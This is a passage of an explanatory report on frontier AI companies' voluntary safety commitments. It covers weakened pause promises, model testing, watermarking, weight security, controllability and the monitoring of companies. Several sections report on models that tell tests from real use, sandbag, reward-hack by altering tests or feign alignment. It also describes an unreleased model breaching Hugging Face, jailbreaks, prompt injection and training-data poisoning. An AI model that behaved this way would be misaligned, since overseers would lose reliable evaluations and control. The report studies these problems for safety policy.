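The complaint under Paragraph VIII is stronger. There, companies promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders help to assess their models. When Fortune asked in April about the institute's role, Google did not answer. Its August statement named the institute, which arguably met the commitment five months late. But Paragraph VIII sets no deadline, so Google could reasonably deny that it had broken the promise as written.

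The timing matters more than the missing name, because if the institute received the model only after the public did, its findings could not have affected Google's decision to release it. The Seoul text allowed this, since the company could decide that outside results were not "appropriate" before the release. Google's compliance with the wording would do little to reassure members of the public who wanted an independent check first.

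The parliamentarians asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and name the outside testers and the dates of their tests. These steps would have settled much of the argument, and none of them requires new research. Other companies had also interpreted the wording loosely. Nolan noted that OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025 because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier.

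### What became of the promises to pause

A company can still publish a late report, but it has to keep a promise to pause at the moment a model becomes dangerous. In July 2026 the seven reviewers of the Future of Life Institute's index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or cancelled promises to pause unilaterally. Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. But some of the companies' own documents support the finding.

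| Company | Earlier promise | Later position | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards | Promises to delay only in certain situations, which depend on competitors | Competitors, uncertain science and politics |
| OpenAI | To release only models it scored as medium risk or lower | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards | Competitors |
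| Google DeepMind | To pause under conditions set out in earlier frameworks | May follow its protocols only if others adopt similar ones | Competitors |
| Meta | To stop developing a model at the critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk | Weakened, according to the reviewers | None reported by the reviewers |

Anthropic made the best-documented change. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the company's old commitment to pause if it lacked the necessary safeguards. The policy that replaced it in February 2026 separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.

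Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, though Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing.

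Both promises also apply only to models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. They would not cover a model that could help students build biological weapons but could not replace Anthropic's researchers. For that danger, the company plans to maintain or improve the safeguards it introduced in 2025.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It argued that if it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who did not think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

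The company also said the science had fallen short of its expectations. It had expected that crossing a threshold would produce clear evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act, but its tests gave ambiguous results. It added that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards in its old policy. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

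The history of the policy fits this explanation fairly well. The promise helped to close an adoption gap, where methods were within reach. Anthropic says the promise pushed it to develop better filters against weapons requests, and it found the safeguards feasible at a reasonable cost. But it rewrote the policy before reaching the levels with a knowledge gap, where nobody knew how to provide the safeguards. A promise to pause would matter most at those levels, since a company that already has the safeguards has no need to stop.

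Anthropic had also loosened smaller commitments. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. In May, the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers those safeguards had to stop. Anthropic argued that the main danger at that level was large numbers of users getting past its filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little risk. That may be correct, but it is difficult for an outsider to tell, because a company that had failed to meet the old standard could give the same explanation. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the policy, five of them from 2026.

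People disagree about whether Anthropic's old promise was ever binding. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider pointed out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A critic replied in the post's discussion on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic employees had described the promise as binding more than a dozen times. Both can be right, because the policy's text allowed the company to revise the promise while some of its staff encouraged people to rely on it.

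OpenAI changed its policy earlier, in April 2025. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements in response to a rival. The news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked this to growing pressure to release models quickly. But in its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI still promised not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it had sufficiently minimised the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also required safeguards during development, even if it did not plan to release the model.

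Google DeepMind explained its condition in February 2025 by calling the safety of frontier AI a global public good. It argued that some safeguards do little for society unless every company with dangerous models adopts them. The reviewers later judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier promises to pause.

Meta's original wording was the simplest of the four. Meta wrote "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. But the same framework limited some security measures to what was "commercially practicable", so it already allowed for business considerations. The reviewers found that Meta had since backed away from the promise to stop.

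### Whether competition is a good reason

The argument about competitors is serious. If the most careful company pauses, it may delay a danger only briefly, and the field may lose the company most likely to discover and publicise a problem.

But every company can make the same argument about the others. Suppose 100 people are trying to build a weapon, and none of them could do it without AI. With either of two models alone, 30 would succeed, and with both, 32 would. Each company can correctly say that its own model adds only two successes, since 30 people would have succeeded with the other model alone, even though all 32 needed AI to succeed.

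Some companies guard against part of this problem by measuring models against a fixed year in their thresholds. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a beginner with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic compares models with the AI of 2023 in its threshold on new weapons. With a fixed baseline, a model does not become acceptable merely because its rivals are equally dangerous. But the problem returns if the company then looks at its competitors to decide whether to pause.

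The Seoul commitments contain no exception based on what competitors do. The first sixteen signatories made their promises together, which should have reduced the fear of stopping alone. A company could still argue that its thresholds might depend on how much risk it adds to what rivals already impose, because the commitments let it base thresholds on almost any factor. That would satisfy the letter of the commitments while allowing the total risk to rise without limit.

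By the middle of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. None of them offered to stop first. The institute noted that all the statements depended on companies in several countries stopping at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

### A pause in practice

OpenAI then paused part of its work without waiting for the others. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes two reasons for concern. There was preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

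For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold longer while it collected more evidence of alignment. It also isolated its research systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would need about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored.

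Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety, and that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing at the Critical level. The threshold therefore seems to have had some effect, although the Hugging Face breach gave OpenAI another strong reason to act. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold and set out stronger safeguards for its release.

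OpenAI also decided to rewrite the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the document dated from 2023 and that models were now reaching the critical levels it described. OpenAI's reason this time was that the old rules no longer suited its models or the ways it tested them, not that its competitors were ignoring those rules.

The pause is evidence that a leading company will sometimes stop alone. It is much weaker evidence about what a company would do in the situation Anthropic described, in which the necessary safeguards do not exist and a rival is close behind. OpenAI knew how to isolate a computer network and could do much of the work in weeks. Nobody has yet seen what a company would do if the work might take years.

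## Four listed practices and how well anyone knew how to do them

Engineers know how to isolate a network, but some items on the government lists call for methods that nobody had when the lists came out. The four practices in this section span most of that range: testing models, marking AI-generated content, protecting model weights and making models controllable.

Much of the public evidence on the state of the science comes from the International AI Safety Report, a series that the countries at Bletchley commissioned. Yoshua Bengio chairs the series, and more than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full control over the content. They summarise evidence and make no specific policy recommendations, according to the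 Australian government's *Second key update* (2025).

### Testing models for dangerous abilities

*Read the Frontier AI Trends Report* describes three kinds of test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs. AISI automatically asks a model hundreds of questions to gauge its abilities quickly. It gets specialists in a particular threat to probe the model at length. It also runs studies, similar to drug trials, that measure how much AI helps people such as novices or computer science students with a potentially harmful task.

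The AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, described evaluation as "a nascent and fast-developing field of science" in an early account of its approach. But testers could already find failures. In April 2024, a month before the Seoul commitments, the institute tested publicly available models and found that even basic jailbreaks got past their safeguards, according to its *Fourth progress report*.

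Finding a failure in a model is much easier than showing that it has none. If a tester gets a model to write a program that breaks into a bank's network, the model can clearly do it. If the tester can't get such a program, the model may lack the ability, or the tester may have asked in the wrong way.

Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a new model has this ability, and their test would reveal it 70% of the time if it did. Out of 100 such models, 50 would pass because they lack the ability and 15 would pass although they have it. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability is therefore 15 out of 65, or about 23%. This is lower than 50%, but few people would consider it low enough to call the model safe.

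Testers can improve their odds of finding an ability by spending more time, removing the model's safeguards or training it further on the task, all of which the UK catalogue recommended. If the test caught the ability 95% of the time, the chance would fall to about 5%. But nobody knows the true figure for a real test, because measuring it would require a list of everything the model can do.

Tests also go out of date. The mid-2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a UK government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, compared with every eight months before.

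#### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Fattahi's (2026) summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a further problem among the report's main findings: models are learning to distinguish safety tests from real use, which makes the tests less reliable.

Tests often contain clues that they are tests. The company in the scenario may have an invented name, or somebody may have left a password where it is unusually easy to find. These clues can matter even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone, because it may have learned during training that such prompts call for extra caution.

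The danger with tests of ability is that a model performs below its best, which researchers call sandbagging. In the example above, suppose sandbagging cuts the test's chance of revealing the ability from 70% to 20%. If the model passed, there would still be a 44% chance that it could break into the bank, only slightly below the testers' initial 50%.

Tests of what a model tends to do are affected more. Suppose a model behaves honestly in all 1,000 trials. If the trials resemble real use, a statistician can be 95% confident that it behaves dishonestly less than about 0.3% of the time. For a model that handles a million requests a day, that could still mean about 3,000 incidents daily. But if the model can recognise the trials, the figure applies only to its behaviour in trials. More trials wouldn't help, just as measuring more cars beside a visible speed camera reveals little about how people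 drive elsewhere.

Researchers can make tests more realistic, for example by basing them on requests from real users. They can also look inside a model for activity that accompanies test-like prompts, suppress it and see whether its behaviour changes. The second method is promising, but it depends on understanding the model's internals, which is an unsolved problem.

Developers and governments have become careful about what they conclude from tests. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, describing the model and its test results. In February 2026 it also began publishing separate risk reports, which consider its models' capabilities and safeguards together. AISI still does not certify any model as safe.

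#### Models that nobody tests

Some of the shortfall comes from the scope of the commitments, not from gaps in the science. In the White House commitments, companies promised to red-team major public releases, so the promise doesn't cover a model that only employees use. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that companies may never evaluate some of these internal models, although they can be more dangerous than the public ones. Staff may use versions without safeguards, versions with extra training in hacking or biology, and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave in order to study the results.

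The essay recommends that companies keep an inventory of such models and automatically select the ones that need full testing. A company could start on this immediately, and could also extend testing to specialised systems, which the White House commitments probably did not cover. Fattahi reports that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse.

Companies therefore leave some models untested, and they are limited in what they can conclude when a model passes. More testing would solve only the first problem.

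### Marking AI-generated content

The lists differed most on this subject, since the UK suggested research while the other two asked for deployment. The two main methods work very differently.

#### Watermarks in text

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from many candidates. To add a watermark, the company uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into two halves, which researchers often call green and red. It then makes the model slightly favour green words. The division changes at every step, so a reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green words.

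In ordinary text, about half the words will be green by chance, so a 200-word passage would usually contain between 86 and 114 of them. If the watermark raises the share to 70%, the passage contains 140. The probability of that happening by chance is less than one in ten million, so anyone running the detector can be very confident that the text came from the model.

Short passages are much harder to detect. At the same rate, a 20-word message would contain 14 green words, a count that unmarked text would reach by chance about 6% of the time. The method also works only when the model has a choice of words. If a user asks for the first lines of a famous speech, only one next word is right at each point, so favouring green words would introduce mistakes.

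Editing weakens the signal. If a student rewrites half of the 200-word passage, the number of green words falls to around 120. An unmarked passage reaches that number about 0.3% of the time, so a university that used 120 as its limit would falsely accuse the writers of about 30 in every 10,000 honest essays. Paraphrasing the whole passage with another AI model can remove the signal altogether, as the UK government noted in 2023. A person who runs a model on their own computer can also leave the watermark out.

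A company also has to decide who can use the detector. A forger with access can keep editing text until it passes, but without public access, teachers and journalists have to rely on the company to check text for them.

#### Signed provenance data

Images and audio can carry watermarks too, usually as small changes spread across the file. Companies can also attach a signed record of where the file came from. The program that makes an image computes a short code from its contents, called a hash, adds details such as the program's name and the date, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. If somebody alters the image, the hash no longer matches, and nobody can forge the signature without the secret key. C2PA, a standard that Adobe and Microsoft helped found, works this way.

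The mathematics behind digital signatures is decades old and very reliable, but people can remove the record without breaking the signature. A screenshot copies the picture but not the attached data, and some websites strip that data when users upload a file. The result looks like any other image without a record, and most images ever made have none.

Signed data is therefore much better at helping honest people prove where something came from than at catching dishonest ones. A newspaper can use it to show that a photograph is its own, but a fraudster will delete it. A valid signature doesn't prove that what a picture shows is real either, since somebody could use a signing camera to photograph a fake image on a screen.

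#### How far companies have got

Wang and colleagues found that Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all introduced watermarks or provenance data for images or audio by the end of 2024. Google also began watermarking text from its Gemini models that year, although none of the companies had promised the White House that they would mark text.

The wording of the American commitment leaves other gaps. The White House exempted the default voices of AI assistants and content that people can readily distinguish from reality. Each company promised a tool for recognising content from its own systems. A journalist with a suspicious video might therefore have to try each company's tool, and even if none recognised the video, it could still have come from a downloaded model.

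Experts still had modest expectations of these methods in 2026. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, which covers the latest International AI Safety Report, says that provenance tags and watermarks can support reviews of incidents after harm has occurred. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists tools to detect AI-generated content among the things the report's experts think society still needs to develop.

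More companies could adopt signed records now, and websites could preserve and display them, which would help people find out where a picture came from. But signed records would not solve the problem of making a mark that survives a determined forger. No one yet knows how to do that, and text remains the hardest case.

### Protecting model weights

Security is the practice best suited to a list, because people have protected valuable secrets for a long time. But the lists did not specify which attackers a company should be able to stop, and the measures needed depend on how capable the attacker is.

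*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) supplied the missing scale. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from frontier AI companies and the US government. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords and bribing employees to a military takeover, and found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of them.

Stealing a model is attractive because training one costs far more than running it. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, while producing 750 words with a similar model cost less than half a cent. At least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

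The researchers defined five security levels (SLs), each of which includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that makes weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
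| SL4 | Leading state hackers on standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top-priority operations | Complete isolation from other networks, eight independent layers |

The hardware limit at SL4 can slow the theft of model weights even after a thief has broken in. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while an answer to a customer takes up only a few kilobytes. A device limited to 100 kilobytes a second can send about 30 long answers a second, but a thief would need about 230 days to copy two terabytes through it, which leaves a lot of time to notice the theft. A popular service would need a higher limit. RAND's experts argued heatedly about the idea. Some considered it incredibly useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

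The experts largely agreed on what the lower levels, SL1 and SL2, should contain, and many believed that companies had already adopted many of the measures. Their views on the higher levels ranged from SL3 being enough to keep out every attacker to no system being able to seriously hinder the strongest states. They also disagreed about whether a company had to limit access to weights to a few dozen people or fewer.

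#### Where the companies stand

No company publishes its security level. In *Security*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, the speaker estimated that most AI laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Some researchers still kept weights on their laptops, which SL2 does not allow. By mid-2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* placed the leading companies at roughly SL3, with a few measures from SL4. Anthropic, for example, limited which programs could run and how fast data could leave its network, but it did not enforce the speed limit in hardware, which SL4 requires.

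The same essay describes several lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. In March, a misconfigured website system revealed information about its Mythos Preview model early, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code program. In April, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview itself. Using a model without permission is less serious than stealing its weights. Still, the website and contractor lapses were failures at ordinary tasks that security staff already know how to do.

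Companies have reasons to move slowly. RAND expected SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than the levels below it. A researcher who could once open a model in seconds might need a colleague's approval and a special room. Money seems a smaller obstacle than delay, at least for OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026. A company that slows its researchers down may lose ground to one that doesn't. A shared commitment could help with this problem if it named a level. Anthropic has moved in that direction. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that its 2026 policy recommends that the whole industry adopt RAND's SL4 and protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

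Meanwhile, attackers are improving. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the average time from discovering a software flaw to confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. If AI gives a criminal gang the skills of an intelligence agency, a company that stays at SL3 becomes less secure.

#### What remains unsolved against the strongest states

RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible, mostly for engineering reasons. It had deliberately left out measures that needed novel research or might prove infeasible, but companies could not yet buy many of the products that SL5 called for. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement when it loosened its promise to pause.

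The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, has since tried to work out the details. It wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft, is designed to counter an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the resources of a state.

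Under the draft, a company would keep its most important models in sealed parts of a network with no outside connections. Each sealed part would sit in a single building, and large transfers between them would travel on encrypted disks. This would make it difficult or impossible to train one model across several distant data centres. The draft lists as an open question whether encrypted long-distance connections could be made safe enough to allow such training.

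Chips are another obstacle. At SL5, an AI chip should protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around it. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and that manufacturers generally do not try to defend chips against physical attacks. New hardware features take years to develop, so a company that wants them in 2029 has to ask for them well in advance.

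Companies also lack a government's powers to investigate their staff. The draft proposes interviews, monitoring and a rule that nobody works alone near the most sensitive equipment, but leaves open whether any private vetting would be enough. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, calls for a national effort.

RAND considered only theft, while the task force also wants to stop sabotage, including text that an attacker plants in training data to change how a model behaves. Detecting such text reliably does need a scientific breakthrough, and Thiergart and colleagues describe it as an open research problem. They recommend holding outside data in a separate area for automated and human checks, but admit that a sophisticated attacker could get past the best available defences.

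Protecting the weights also does not protect the ideas behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and know-how that make models better, and identifies 44 ways to steal them. An engineer can pass on some of these ideas in a brief conversation, which limits on outgoing data will not prevent.

Even so, a company at SL2 knows what to do next, roughly what it will cost and which attackers it will stop. Up to SL4, the gap is mainly that companies have not adopted measures they already know how to implement.

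### Making models controllable

Controllability has no equivalent of RAND's security levels, and the lists included little on it beyond research. A company that moves its weights from laptops to a server has fewer laptops to secure, but one that researches alignment may find a way to align its model or may only find that an idea doesn't work.

Training on feedback is the main method companies have, and it works well enough that hundreds of millions of people find chatbots useful and mostly polite. But it rewards whatever gets a high rating, which may differ from what the developer wanted.

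A company might train a model to repair software by rewarding it whenever the repaired program passes a set of automatic tests. The model could learn to fix the program, or it could learn to alter the tests so that a broken program passes, which researchers call reward hacking. The company can forbid changes to the tests, but the model may then learn to write code that works only on the tested cases. Each correction rules out one bad solution but doesn't show that the model has learned the intended one.

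To make this practice dependable, developers would need a way to distinguish a model that has learned the intended goal from one that has learned to earn high ratings. The two may behave identically during testing. If the model can recognise tests, more testing of the same kind will not tell them apart.

#### Looking inside a model

Interpretability researchers record the numbers inside a model as it processes text and look for patterns that accompany a particular idea, such as deception. They can strengthen or weaken a pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes. If weakening the deception pattern makes a model more honest, the pattern probably has something to do with deception.

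Researchers can now study models in commercial use, not just toy ones. But a monitor based on such patterns has the same weakness as a test of ability. Researchers know where to look if it flags something, but if it doesn't, the model may be honest or may be deceiving people in a way unlike the examples used to build the monitor.

Researchers can measure this weakness on models with planted flaws. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions models that pretend to be aligned and models that sandbag. This is progress because researchers can now show publicly when a method fails. But a recently planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose on its own over months of training.

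#### What scientists and companies said in 2026

According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that technical safeguards were improving but that people could still get around them, for instance with prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). It also found that how models work had not been researched enough and that new capabilities were unpredictable.

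OpenAI held back its largest planned training run to collect more evidence of alignment, which suggests it had similar doubts. A company with a reliable procedure for aligning a model could have applied it and carried on.

Thiergart and colleagues' security plan is based on treating a misaligned model as a kind of disloyal employee, who might sabotage research or try to copy itself to outside computers. Security staff at leading laboratories helped with this plan, which allows for the failure of alignment, though being named in the acknowledgements doesn't mean that they or their companies endorse every sentence.

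Some of the goals that companies have set themselves in this area share the weakness of the government lists. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that the company met a goal of launching "moonshot R&D" projects by choosing two and starting work on them, and met another by writing an internal report on how long to keep data. Both steps may be useful, but a company can complete either without making any model safer.

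Even before alignment is solved, a company can give the researchers working on it more computing power, let outsiders study its models and delay a release when the evidence is poor. These steps make it more likely that somebody finds a solution, or that a company notices the lack of one in time.

### Whether several imperfect layers are enough

Many developers combine several weak methods, a strategy known as defence-in-depth, and don't think they need a perfect one. The International AI Safety Report's second update of 2025 judged that combining safeguards during training, at release and in later monitoring strengthens overall protection. Help Net Security reproduces the usual picture of this strategy, a stack of Swiss cheese slices in which a danger gets through only where the holes line up.

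Several imperfect safeguards can together stop nearly all dangerous requests. Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests, a filter blocks 90% of those it would have answered, and a second filter catches 90% of the answers that remain. Only one dangerous request in 1,000 would succeed. Someone who tried 1,000 different requests would still have a 63% chance of at least one success, but the company could treat blocked requests as warnings and ban that person after the first ten.

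This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. A request disguised as a scene from a novel may get past the model and both filters for the same reason, particularly if the company trained all three on similar examples. If each filter stopped only half of the requests that got past the model, 2.5% would succeed, 25 times as many as before.

RAND's researchers recommend several independent layers of security because they expect attackers to have abilities that defenders don't know about. They also warn that extra protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in protection against another. For example, heavily securing one system does little for a company that keeps an unprotected copy of the weights on another.

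There is good evidence for layering safeguards against misuse. In 2024 basic jailbreaks defeated the models the British institute tested. By 2026 the international experts found that safeguards had improved, though there was still no complete defence against jailbreaks. Imperfect safeguards are still worth having because they can stop most criminals, who are not experts. The argument is much weaker for models with published weights, whose misuse, IISD notes, is harder to prevent and trace.

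Layers might also limit the damage from a model with the wrong aims. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against such a model to overlap substantially with those against foreign spies, though their first draft contains no measures designed specifically for such a model. For example, a limit on how fast data can leave a building works equally well whether a spy or a model is trying to send the weights out, and the company doesn't have to understand the model's aims to use it.

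This is probably the best reason to think that people could use powerful models safely before they know how to align them. But the strongest version requires isolation that no company has yet achieved and that would be impractical for a model serving customers over the internet. RAND's own plan for SL5 makes an exception for the weights of models used this way.

The other difficulty is that a company builds a model to use its work. If an isolated model designs its successor or writes software for a power station, the company has to take the results out of isolation. The speed limit would stop terabytes of weights from getting out, but a harmful change to a program can fit in a single line, and somebody would have to find that line among the harmless ones.

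## Checking, enforcement and the people the lists left out

Companies could eventually learn from research how to test a model properly or keep it under control, but someone would still have to decide who checks that they do so, what happens if they don't, and whose interests count when somebody draws up a list. Governments could have settled these matters in 2023 with what they already knew.

### Nobody to check

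The White House set up no system for monitoring its commitments, and Wang and colleagues considered this the commitments' key design flaw. The British and Seoul documents also named nobody to check on the companies. The G7, a group of seven large democracies that meets together with the EU, came closest to providing such checks. The European Commission (2023) published the G7's own voluntary list, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, on 30 October 2023, three days after the UK catalogue.

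The code lists 11 actions for organisations to take. Much of it repeats the American list, sometimes in the same words. It adds watching for misuse after release, publishing risk management policies, helping to write technical standards, and protecting personal data and copyrighted material. It also covers more kinds of harm than the Seoul text does, including disinformation, discrimination and threats to human rights.

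The G7 governments promised to develop proposals for monitoring how organisations carried out these actions. In February 2025 the OECD launched a scheme in which organisations answer questions about their practices and the OECD publishes the answers. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) counted 39 questions in the first version, on subjects from risk assessment to watermarks.

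The OECD published 25 reports in 2025 and another 35 by 19 November 2026. According to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, the first participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a preparatory school in South Korea. Of the 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues reviewed, nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. Three of the 24 came from organisations with fewer than ten employees. Neither Meta nor xAI is named among the organisations that reported.

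A second version of the scheme followed in May 2026, and the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report under it. About 20 had done so by 19 November. Mistral AI, which still had no safety framework that summer, had pledged but not yet reported. It may still do so, since the OECD accepts reports at any time.

These reports show how a company organises its work on risk, such as which committees it has and which policies it has written, but they are much less useful for judging whether the work is any good. Bogen and colleagues found most answers high-level and difficult to verify. Most organisations did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones, and they rarely gave figures, such as error rates. The reports, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages, were hard to compare because some covered particular models and others covered the whole organisation.

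Part of the problem was that many of the questions amounted to "Does your organization do X?" Suppose two companies answer that they red-team their models. One gives 50 specialists two months and fixes what they find, and the other gives two interns an afternoon. Both answers are true, but a reader may not be able to see the difference. A year before the scheme began, *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) had found the same weakness in government transparency requirements, which set no standards for how companies should report their evaluations.

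According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff check that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The OECD may remove an organisation from its web page for giving false information or acting against its own report, but someone else would first have to discover the problem, and nobody is assigned to do that.

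The second version is simpler for small businesses and has separate questions for organisations that build models and those that only use them. *Unmitigated?* (2026) points out that it still doesn't ask which AI risks a company faces or which safeguard deals with which risk. A company could therefore describe its risk management at length without naming any risks.

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* says that participants strongly objected to anyone ranking the reports, because a ranking could penalise honesty. The concern is fair, since a company that admits to three failed tests may look worse than one that ran no tests. But if nobody compares the reports, a careful company gets little credit for its care. Bogen and colleagues suspected that some companies would resist closer comparison because it might expose gaps in their practices.

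Experience with a stricter scheme suggests that they were right to worry about participation. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI developers on how much they disclose. Fourteen companies submitted reports for the 2024 edition, but only seven of the 23 contacted did so in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer. The researchers scored six companies that had not submitted reports, and governments running a voluntary scheme could do the same.

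### What it costs to keep a promise alone

None of the lists included a penalty, so a company that broke a promise risked little more than bad publicity. It might also gain a lot. Suppose two companies, Acorn and Bramble, both promise to test each new model for three months before releasing it. Each can keep its promise or release its models early. The table gives invented figures for their yearly profits, in billions of dollars.

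| | Bramble keeps its promise | Bramble breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| **Acorn keeps its promise** | Acorn 10, Bramble 10 | Acorn 4, Bramble 14 |
| **Acorn breaks its promise** | Acorn 14, Bramble 4 | Acorn 7, Bramble 7 |

A company that releases early while its rival waits takes many of the rival's customers. If both release early, neither gains customers, and both spend money repairing faulty models.

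If Bramble keeps its promise, Acorn earns $14 billion by breaking its own and $10 billion by keeping it. If Bramble breaks its promise, Acorn earns $7 billion by breaking its own and $4 billion by keeping it. Acorn therefore earns more by breaking its promise whatever Bramble does, and Bramble is in the same position. Both release early and earn $7 billion each, although each would have earned $10 billion if both had kept their promises. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The public may do even worse, because the table leaves out the damage that a faulty model does to other people.

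Signing a list together doesn't change what the companies would earn from each choice, but a fine does. If a government fined each company $5 billion for releasing early, Acorn would earn more by waiting, whatever Bramble did. It would earn $10 billion instead of $9 billion if Bramble kept its promise, and $4 billion instead of $2 billion if Bramble broke it.

The fine only works if someone catches the company. If inspectors discover one early release in five, the fine has to exceed $20 billion to have the same effect, and if nobody checks, no fine is large enough. Adding only penalties or only inspectors to the lists would therefore not have helped much.

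Voluntary promises can work without fines because companies compete for years. Acorn gains $4 billion in the year it breaks its promise. But if Bramble then breaks its own, Acorn earns $7 billion instead of $10 billion in each later year, and after two such years it has lost more than it gained. This only deters Acorn if Bramble can notice the breach, which again requires some kind of checking. Deterrence also fails if Acorn believes that the first company to build a very powerful system will win for good, since it would then have no reason to worry about later years.

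The figures may also be too pessimistic. If customers cared a lot about testing, Acorn might earn only $9 billion by releasing early while Bramble waited. Each company would then want to keep its promise as long as the other did. Companies would mostly need to be confident about what their rivals were doing, and a joint promise with good public reports might be enough.

It is hard to know which version is closer to the truth. When Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind weakened their promises to pause, all three cited competitors, as one would expect if the original table were roughly right. But a company that wanted to drop a promise for some other reason could also cite competitors, because they are a convenient explanation.

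### Who was missing from Bletchley

The public was not represented in the negotiations between governments and companies, and some of those who might have represented it complained. On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit at Bletchley Park, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Rishi Sunak an open letter. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), a British federation of unions, coordinated it with two British campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO and several international union bodies among the signatories.

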